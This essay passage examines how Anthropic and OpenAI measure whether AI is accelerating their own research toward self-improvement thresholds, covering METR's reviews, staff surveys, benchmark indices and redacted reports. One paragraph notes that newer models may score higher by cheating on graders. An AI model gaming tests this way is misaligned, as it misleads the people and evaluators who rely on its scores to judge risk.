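Anthropic's threshold for AI research is based on the speed of progress, not a test score. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company would reach it when its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Coding tests provide little evidence about this if every strong model passes them. In a forum comment, wunan relays a claim that an Anthropic system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) described all of its AI research tests as close to saturation. wunan also mentions that the heaviest users among Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at a median of 2 times and a mean of over 3.

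Anthropic's February 2026 report relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and their framing. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. METR also thought the report's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

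Much of the other evidence was private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists Anthropic's internal research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. So automated tests still informed the decision, but outsiders could not examine them the way OpenAI's engineers had examined SWE-bench Verified.

By the autumn, Anthropic was publishing estimates of the speed-up itself. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an estimate of 1.7 times from the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5.

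### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic then let METR study its internal data from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside check so far of the evidence that has replaced coding tests. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI use, again with much uncertainty.

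Benchmark graders still influence the decision indirectly, because one of the main pieces of public evidence is an index that combines Anthropic's scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes Anthropic's threshold of 2.

Grading errors could make this figure too high or too low. If newer models gain more credit by cheating than older ones did, their scores will rise faster than their ability, as Cursor found when it compared Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.6. If tests reject correct work, they lower the strongest models' scores most and could hide part of a real acceleration. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement.

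METR also had interviews, surveys and records of computing use. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these polls little weight because people put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

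The result changed how Anthropic's August report looks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. The public version stated that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that it seemed plausible the company had exceeded 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

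In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development.

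### OpenAI's record of real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* covers work that the company's researchers actually give to coding agents. It estimates that agents completed 46% of tasks needing two to four hours of human work in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

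These figures imply a 50% horizon of under four hours on OpenAI's real tasks, perhaps a tenth of the working-week horizon reported for METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from this data and similar data at Google that benchmarks greatly exaggerate how long a task AI can handle in practice. He blames the need to choose tasks that software can score, which leaves out the messy parts of real work.

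Part of the gap probably comes from this. METR found a similar gap on SWE-bench Verified when maintainers, rather than tests, judged the patches. But the two scales also differ in how they measure time. An OpenAI researcher who knows the company's code can finish a job sooner than a newcomer, so the same job counts as a shorter task. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and they may keep the easiest or the hardest for themselves.

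Records of real work are more direct evidence than a benchmark of the effect on research that OpenAI's threshold describes. Most of these tasks also have no published answer for an agent to find. However, OpenAI estimates both the length of each task and whether the agent succeeded, and nobody outside the company can rerun the tasks.

### Fewer tests, fewer outside checks

Developers can fairly reply that a faulty coding test no longer determines whether a model is judged to have reached a research threshold. Bad tests could make a model fail a third of SWE-Bench Pro without changing Anthropic's estimate of how fast its own research is moving. Errors in public benchmarks therefore matter less for this decision than they did in 2024, when OpenAI counted solved GitHub issues towards a risk level.

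The replacements have errors too, and these are harder to detect. Outsiders found many of the faults in SWE-bench because they could read the tasks, rerun the tests and look at other people's patches. They cannot inspect a private survey or an internal index this way. When METR got access to Anthropic's evidence, it disagreed with Anthropic about how close the company's models were to the threshold.

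The public largely has to take even that check on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is serious if faster progress is itself the danger, but it does not explain why the public version of the August report sounded more certain than the private one.

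METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but the companies give it free access to their models. It reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR says that it did not change its conclusions at OpenAI's request, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.
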